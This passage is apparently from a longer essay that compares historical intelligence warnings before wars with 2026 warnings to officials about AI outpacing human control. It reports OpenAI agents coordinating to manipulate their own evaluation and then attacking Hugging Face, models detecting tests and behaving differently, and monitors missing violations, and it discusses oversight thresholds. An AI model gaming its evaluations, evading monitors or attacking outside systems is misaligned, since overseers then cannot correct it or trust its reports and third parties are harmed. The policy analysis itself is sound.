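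The cases in earlier sections suggest that a warner's credibility depends on new evidence, motives and past record. Colin Powell treated Pat Lang's message about Kuwait as a personal opinion partly because it contained no new evidence. John McCone, the CIA director in 1962, suspected that the Soviets would put missiles in Cuba, but Kent thought that a hunch would not have changed anyone's mind even if McCone had pressed it on the president. Leaders also consider what the warner stands to gain, which is why Stalin discounted Churchill's warnings and European governments discounted those of the Poles and Swedes over Crimea. A record of false alarms damages credibility, and a missed threat, such as Charles Allen's in 1973, may do so too.

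A warner who focuses on persuading may be tempted to exaggerate. Kent told his trainees that the surest way to jolt officials was to push a conclusion beyond the evidence, and that analysts seldom did this, with good reason: "It ain't honest. It ain't prudent." In an earlier essay he wrote that analysts wish to know everything, to be believed and to influence policy, and that those who put influence first end up sounding like "just another policy voice". The false warning about Iraq in 2002 supports his view, since it was one reason the French and Germans doubted the true warning about Ukraine twenty years later.

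Davis proposes that officials help choose which dangers to watch, which would involve them before analysts have anything to persuade them of. Analysts would evaluate possible responses, but officials would make the recommendations and choices. His rough model is Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee, where policy officials sit beside intelligence officers, though he admits he may be romanticizing it. The committee did not produce a new assessment of the Falklands before the Argentine invasion, and it lent its name to the Iraq dossier.

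### The case against persuading

Some people think analysts should stop once they have given an honest judgment. Pielke's *The Politicization of Intelligence* quotes Robert Hutchings, who chaired the National Intelligence Council after the invasion of Iraq. He held himself accountable for telling the truth to people in power, but not for the decision to go to war, and he accepted that leaders often had valid reasons to disregard his council. Leaders weigh drawbacks that analysts do not see, and voters can remove them if they get it wrong. If analysts competed to persuade leaders, the most eloquent would win, even if they were not the most accurate.

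This argument does not excuse analysts from making judgments. At a hearing in 2026, senators asked Gabbard whether Iran had posed an imminent threat before the American attack, and she replied that this was for the president to determine. *When Intelligence Stops Judging, It Stops Mattering*, published in The Contrarian, objects that intelligence agencies exist to assess an adversary's capability, intentions and timing. The president decides how to respond to a threat, but he needs someone else's opinion of how close it is.

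Neither side has much systematic evidence. Advocates of closeness can cite officials who ignored warnings from people they barely knew, while advocates of distance can cite Iraq. Nobody seems to have compared a fair sample of warnings by how closely the analysts worked with the leaders they warned. In the five wars covered in earlier sections, closeness often seems to have made little difference. Zeira met Meir and Dayan regularly but was wrong, and Lang was right but failed to convince the senior officers he had access to.

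Analysts can press leaders hard to consider a warning and make a decision without pressing for a particular one, which narrows the disagreement. Kent's standard allows this, since he counted a warning as complete only if the official took it seriously enough to call colleagues together and discuss it. Grønning and Stenslie, who put less of the burden on analysts, also allow it. They write in an article for KCSI, a center for intelligence studies at King's College London, that a conscious and informed decision not to act counts as a response. Powell gave Lang's warning serious consideration when he checked it against Iraq's ammunition and aircraft. Thatcher's ministers did not do the same for the Falklands in March 1982, because the committee that should have discussed the islands never did.

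## What do these cases imply for warnings about AI that reach officials?

On 29 November 2026 the directors of Britain's AI Security Institute warned Prime Minister Andy Burnham in a letter that artificial intelligence could advance faster than people's ability to control it. The government published the letter the next day, and Burnham discussed it with a committee of MPs. The institute, a government body founded in 2023, tests the most advanced AI models, often before companies release them. Its letter is unusually easy to compare with the warnings in earlier sections because its senders, its wording and the recipient's first reaction are already public.

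### The letter to Burnham

The directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, focused their *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026) on how AI companies use their current models to build the next ones. They think this could lead to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop better successors with no human involvement. They wrote that the prospect "has come a lot closer in recent months", according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*.

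ai-monitor's *#waskannschonpassieren* (2026), a post on a German blog, summarizes the figures behind this claim. Each OpenAI researcher now directs nearly six eight-hour days of AI agents' work for every day of his or her own, up from half a day at the start of the year. Anthropic reports that its models lead 26 percent of its research and development under human supervision, compared with less than 1 percent in February. METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI systems, estimates from internal data that models are now improving about twice as fast as before.

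The directors also gave evidence that supervision is falling behind. About 30,000 agents work at once on Anthropic's internal platform. An automated monitor flags roughly 100,000 transcripts of their work, and people read about 50 of those. In 85 percent of runs in the institute's own tests, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra recognized that it was being tested, although the testers had tried to disguise this. When the testers used Astra to check another model's behavior, it missed 19 percent of the known violations. It missed 51 percent when they also showed it the other model's written reasoning.

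The directors' main conclusion was much less precise than their figures. They said they were still "highly uncertain" but believed that AI could outpace human supervision if development continued on its present path. Neither "could" nor "we believe" is on the British government's scale of likelihood, and "highly uncertain" describes the directors' low confidence rather than how likely they think the outcome is. This may be the honest way to write about something that has never happened, but it left Burnham to estimate the likelihood himself.

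They also admitted that they do not know when AI development will speed up or by how much, according to the business site Inc. Russia. Shortages of computing power and training data could slow it, and so could the models' inability to interpret ambiguous results on their own. Many of the figures come from the companies' own estimates. The AI Security Institute's *Technical primer*, published the same day, adds that people still set research priorities and judge which results to pursue.

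UA.News' *British PM to create AI committee* reports the most important admission for a leader, which is that signs of recursive self-improvement may appear only once it has begun. There may then be no tactical warning, and a government that waits for one will probably act too late.

The letter's practical proposals, as Inc. Russia describes them, are modest. The institute plans to publish draft standards for monitoring advanced models, disclosing automated research and managing risk, which companies would adopt voluntarily. Developers now decide for themselves how much danger is acceptable, and outsiders often cannot check whether they keep to their own limits.

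### Burnham's response

On 30 November Burnham told the Liaison Committee, a group of senior MPs who question the prime minister, that AI was at a tipping point. He read out the directors' conclusion, including the words "highly uncertain". 10 Downing Street's press release about his evidence, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, left those words out. The public version of the 2002 estimate on Iraq similarly lost its caveats, but this time anyone can check the press release against the letter.

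Burnham announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair. He also wants the G20 countries to agree on a "Manchester Compact" during Britain's presidency in 2027. Under its four principles, people would be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in, developers would be open about risks, independent experts would check how developers manage those risks, and governments would keep the technology from bad actors. The institute is to publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami.

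This was a fast response compared with 1982, when Thatcher's Defence Committee went fifteen months without discussing the Falklands. The letter probably did not cause it, because Burnham spoke to Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, and Demis Hassabis, the chair of Google DeepMind, on 28 November, the day before the date on the letter. He then asked the institute to publish the letter. He may already have made up his mind and wanted evidence he could show to MPs and other governments.

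A cyberattack may have mattered as much. In the week before the hearing, it forced some services of the Department for Work and Pensions offline, and Burnham said the attackers had used AI tools. In The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*, Tom Ough of the website UnHerd says it took both the attack and the letter to get Burnham "truly exercised" about AI. If so, Burnham was like Nimitz before Midway, who had a recent disaster in mind when his warning arrived.

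Burnham had been calmer less than three months earlier. When Ed Davey, the Liberal Democrat leader, asked him about the dangers in September, he replied that AI posed risks to national security but could also make the country safer, according to LBC's *PM acknowledges AI 'risks'*. The institute had been close to his predecessor, Keir Starmer. Jade Leung, its chief technology officer and Starmer's AI adviser, said in May that how slowly governments move compared with the technology kept her up at night, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). An institution can lose much of its influence when the leader who listened to it leaves office.

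Critics think Burnham is still too slow. Ough writes that it "reflects poorly on him that it has taken this long". Labour's 2024 manifesto promised binding regulation of the few companies that build the most powerful models. LabourList complained in *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025) that no bill had appeared. Downing Street's announcement did not include one, though it promised a bill on the cyber defenses of essential services. The G20 leaders will not meet in Britain until November 2027, and Burnham himself said waiting until then would be too late.

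The critics are right about the manifesto, but there is a case for putting an international agreement first. Suppose that uncontrolled AI would cost Britain 1,000 and a strict British law would cost 5. Most of the leading companies are American, so the law alone might prevent only half a percent of the loss, or 5, and would not be worth passing even if disaster were certain. If an international agreement at the same cost prevented 20 percent of the loss, it would be worthwhile at any probability above 2.5 percent. These numbers are invented and leave out the chance that a British law would persuade other countries to follow. They also don't justify neglecting cheaper measures, such as making transparency a condition of operating in Britain, which Stuart Harvey, the head of the software company Datactic, suggests in ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*.

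### Warnings in the United States

American officials have had more dramatic evidence than British officials. In July about 1,200 OpenAI agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, coordinated for five days to manipulate their own evaluation. About 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to ai-monitor, OpenAI noticed only when Hugging Face reported the break-in.

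Also in July, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the American government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination, according to IFP, a Washington think tank. In September Jacob Coxon, an engineer at Anthropic, resigned and warned publicly that AI companies were gambling with people's lives. Within days Amodei, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Elon Musk agreed that development needed to slow, according to an Associated Press report carried by KSAT.

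President Trump called fears about AI a "hoax". He wrote in September that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", as quoted in WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*. On 29 September he signed an accord with company heads that lists voluntary steps and largely leaves the companies to police themselves. The American counterpart of Britain's AI Security Institute receives about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of the British institute's budget.

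The table separates what these people have done from what observers might conclude about their reasons.

| Who | Documented | Inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Burnham | Read the warning to MPs, set up a Cabinet committee, made AI the main goal of Britain's G20 presidency | That the letter, and not the cyberattack or the calls to company heads, changed his mind |
| Trump | Called the fears a hoax, rejected guardrails, signed a voluntary accord | That he disbelieves the danger, and does not merely think slowing down too costly |
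| Company heads | Agreed that development should slow | That they would slow down if their rivals did not |

Trump's reasons are hard to separate. He has made winning the AI race against China a priority, so he would see a slowdown as very damaging even if he believed the warnings. Calling them a hoax is consistent with both sincere disbelief and wanting them to be false. His position could become clearer if slowing down posed less risk of losing the race. IFP recommends that Washington use its AI dialogue with China to draft joint guidelines and prepare ways to verify them. If both countries could check that the other was complying and Trump still dismissed the danger, the race would no longer explain his position.

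### An unanswered question in New York

On 5 October the New York City Council questioned representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. The council's speaker, Julie Menin, asked each to quantify the risk in a catastrophic worst case. OpenAI's Morgan Dwyer said she did not know, and that it did not matter whether the chance was 1, 10 or 20 percent, because "none of these levels is remotely acceptable". Menin called the answer "flippant at best".

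Dwyer's answer makes sense as a claim that all three figures were above the action threshold. She also proposed a rule that companies should not train models unless they can make an extremely strong case that people can keep them under control.

But her rule requires OpenAI to know that the risk is very low before it trains a model, and she had just said that she did not know the risk. Menin could have asked to see the case for the models OpenAI was training that week. The July attack makes it hard to believe that the company had a strong one for the agents involved. Dwyer then said that OpenAI's commitment to safety was what mattered. This is a weaker answer, because an equally committed company should take very different measures against a 1 percent risk and a 20 percent risk. The council was also considering rules that ranged from disclosure to third-party approval of AI systems. These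 differ greatly in cost, and the size of the risk could affect which of them are worthwhile.

Other people have offered numbers, but the numbers are not comparable. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10 percent. Coxon told the council that "on the current path" humanity was more likely than not to lose control of AI, and that this could end in extinction. He did not say how likely extinction would be after a loss of control, so an official who compared the two estimates might wrongly conclude that Coxon was five times as worried as Hubinger. Coxon's estimate also assumes that nothing changes. If governments act on it and nothing terrible happens, he may seem to have raised a false alarm, just as someone who warns of an attack may when the attacker calls it off.

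### Where the comparison with war holds

Officials can draw different conclusions from the same evidence about AI because they start with different beliefs, as officials did before the five wars. On reading that Anthropic's models lead 26 percent of its research, an official who thinks computers will always need human direction can conclude that the company has better tools, while one who already expected recursive self-improvement will conclude that it has begun.

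Slowing AI research in response to a warning would also delay some of the benefits that officials want from it, such as better health care and economic growth, and could let a rival catch up. These losses would come soon and be easy to see, unlike a disaster that the slowdown had prevented.

Officials also have reason to wonder whether warnings about AI are false alarms. AI Safety Connect's *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026), a joint appeal by three civil-society groups during the UN General Assembly, reminded governments that researchers have warned for more than a decade that advanced AI could escape human control. Years without a loss of control count against that warning only if it could have happened in them, and until recently AI systems could do little research on their own. But because the warning has no date, nobody can show that it was wrong, so the people who gave it cannot build up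 a record that would make officials trust the next one.

The institute has a track record, and it has not been alarmist. In December 2025 it reported that safeguards were improving, that no model had shown harmful or spontaneous behavior in its tests, and that the length of cyber tasks AI could complete alone was doubling every eight months, according to Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body*. By February it put the doubling time at under five months, and it says the strongest models since then have improved even faster.

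On 1 December, two days after the letter, the institute said that two OpenAI models had solved its hardest simulated cyberattack. The Jakarta Post reports that the test took five months to build and that GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in just over five hours, the first time the institute used it. The simulated network had no human defenders, so the result does not show what the model could do against a well-guarded company. But the institute's errors so far have been underestimates, which is a reason to take its letter more seriously.

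### Where the comparison breaks down

Nobody is choosing the date of an AI disaster as Sadat chose 6 October for his attack. Much of the difficulty in 1950, 1982 and 1990 came from having to guess the intentions of an enemy leader who had not yet made up his mind. The people who make the most important decisions about AI run companies, and Burnham can telephone them. He could also ask for their records, or Parliament could pass a law requiring the companies to hand them over, whereas Truman could not compel Mao to do so. Stalin held back from mobilizing for fear of provoking an attack, and that fear has no close equivalent with AI companies. The nearest is a race in which a slowdown by one company or country encourages another to speed up.

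An AI model that recognizes a test and behaves better during it would mislead its testers as thoroughly as the Egyptian exercises misled Israel, whether or not it has anything like an intention to deceive.

The people giving the warnings often have a commercial interest in them, since calling a product dangerously powerful also advertises its power. Darren Jones, a former Cabinet Office minister, noted in September that opinions ranged from "the end of humanity" to "marketing hype" before companies sell shares to the public. Officials can allow for this by asking which facts the companies would rather not publish. The share of research that Claude leads deserves some suspicion because it advertises Anthropic's product. The fact that people read only one in 2,000 of the transcripts Anthropic's monitor flags is more convincing because it reflects poorly on the company. Coxon gave up his job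 to give his warning, so "marketing stunt" is a poor explanation of it.

The institute has an interest in the standards its directors propose, since it would help write them. It also depends on the companies it reports on. Unlike an intelligence service, which can photograph an enemy's tanks without permission, the institute cannot test a model before its release unless the developer agrees. LBC cites a *Financial Times* report in September that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the institute.

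Unlike most of the wartime warnings, which were secret, the AI warnings are mostly public. A public warning does not need to hide its source, as Churchill's message to Stalin did, which made that message easy to doubt. Publication also makes it harder for a leader to claim later that nobody told him, and may let him earn credit for precautions that voters understand. But it encourages warners to write for newspapers as well as for the official who has to decide, and a leader may ask for a public warning because it supports what he already plans to do.

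The most serious difference is that experts disagree about whether the AI threat exists. In October 1973, everyone agreed that Egypt had an army that could cross the Suez Canal. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI, calls large language models, the technology behind today's leading systems, "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence, according to Alliancy's *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence* (2026).

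If LeCun is right, self-improvement would probably stall when research required judgment the models lack. The directors' caveat about ambiguous results points to the same obstacle. His objection does less to weaken their evidence about supervision, because 700 agents without human-level intelligence broke into a real company. An official who agrees with him should think recursive self-improvement unlikely but could still want someone to read more than 50 transcripts.

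Talk of extinction can make the choice look like one between stopping AI and ignoring the warnings. An official who doesn't believe AI could cause extinction may then reject modest precautions as well. Burnham told MPs that it was not "all doom" and that he did not want to be alarmist. Two days later Kanishka Narayan, his AI minister, advised people to open a second bank account in case of cyberattacks, a precaution that even a skeptic about superintelligence could accept.

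### Thresholds that companies set for themselves

AI companies have tried to decide in advance what to do when their models become dangerous. Anthropic had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company dropped the pledge in February 2026 and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

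Anthropic probably retreated from its pledge because the cost of keeping it had become real. The formula for the action threshold offers an easy defense of the retreat, since a pause by one company prevents little harm if its rivals carry on, and may cost the company a great deal. But Anthropic already had rivals when it made the pledge. Washington's condition for crossing the 38th parallel in 1950 also seemed firm until events tested it.

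Companies can still pause without a pledge. On 30 November Amodei said Anthropic was delaying the next stage of its latest model by six weeks to strengthen its safety. However, Anthropic chose when to delay and for how long, and it could have chosen not to delay at all.

Crossing a threshold also achieves nothing by itself. OpenAI has classed GPT-6.2 Astra as "High" for AI self-improvement, its first model to receive that rating. Unless the rating obliges someone at OpenAI to do something that outsiders can check, it will have as little effect as the American watch conditions of July 1990.

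The thresholds are also hard to define. In *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, Krystal Jackson of the Institute for Security and Technology, an American research group, asks how to tell routine AI development from recursive self-improvement. Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, does not want to wait for an answer. His *We must pressure AI companies to immediately limit the use of recursive self improvement* (2026) responds to a joint call by heads of state for control of advanced AI. Immediate limits would remove the need for a threshold, but leaders would have to accept the drawbacks while the evidence was still disputed.

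A threshold that depends on tests may also not be triggered when it should be, because the models can often tell when they are being tested. Governments could use a measure of human supervision instead. For example, they could require a company to stop adding agents whenever people read less than an agreed share of flagged transcripts, and to name the executive responsible for stopping. Companies might respond by flagging fewer transcripts, so inspectors would also have to check the monitor that flags them. But Anthropic evidently already has this figure for its own platform, and regulators could use this measure without first agreeing on what counts as recursive self-improvement.
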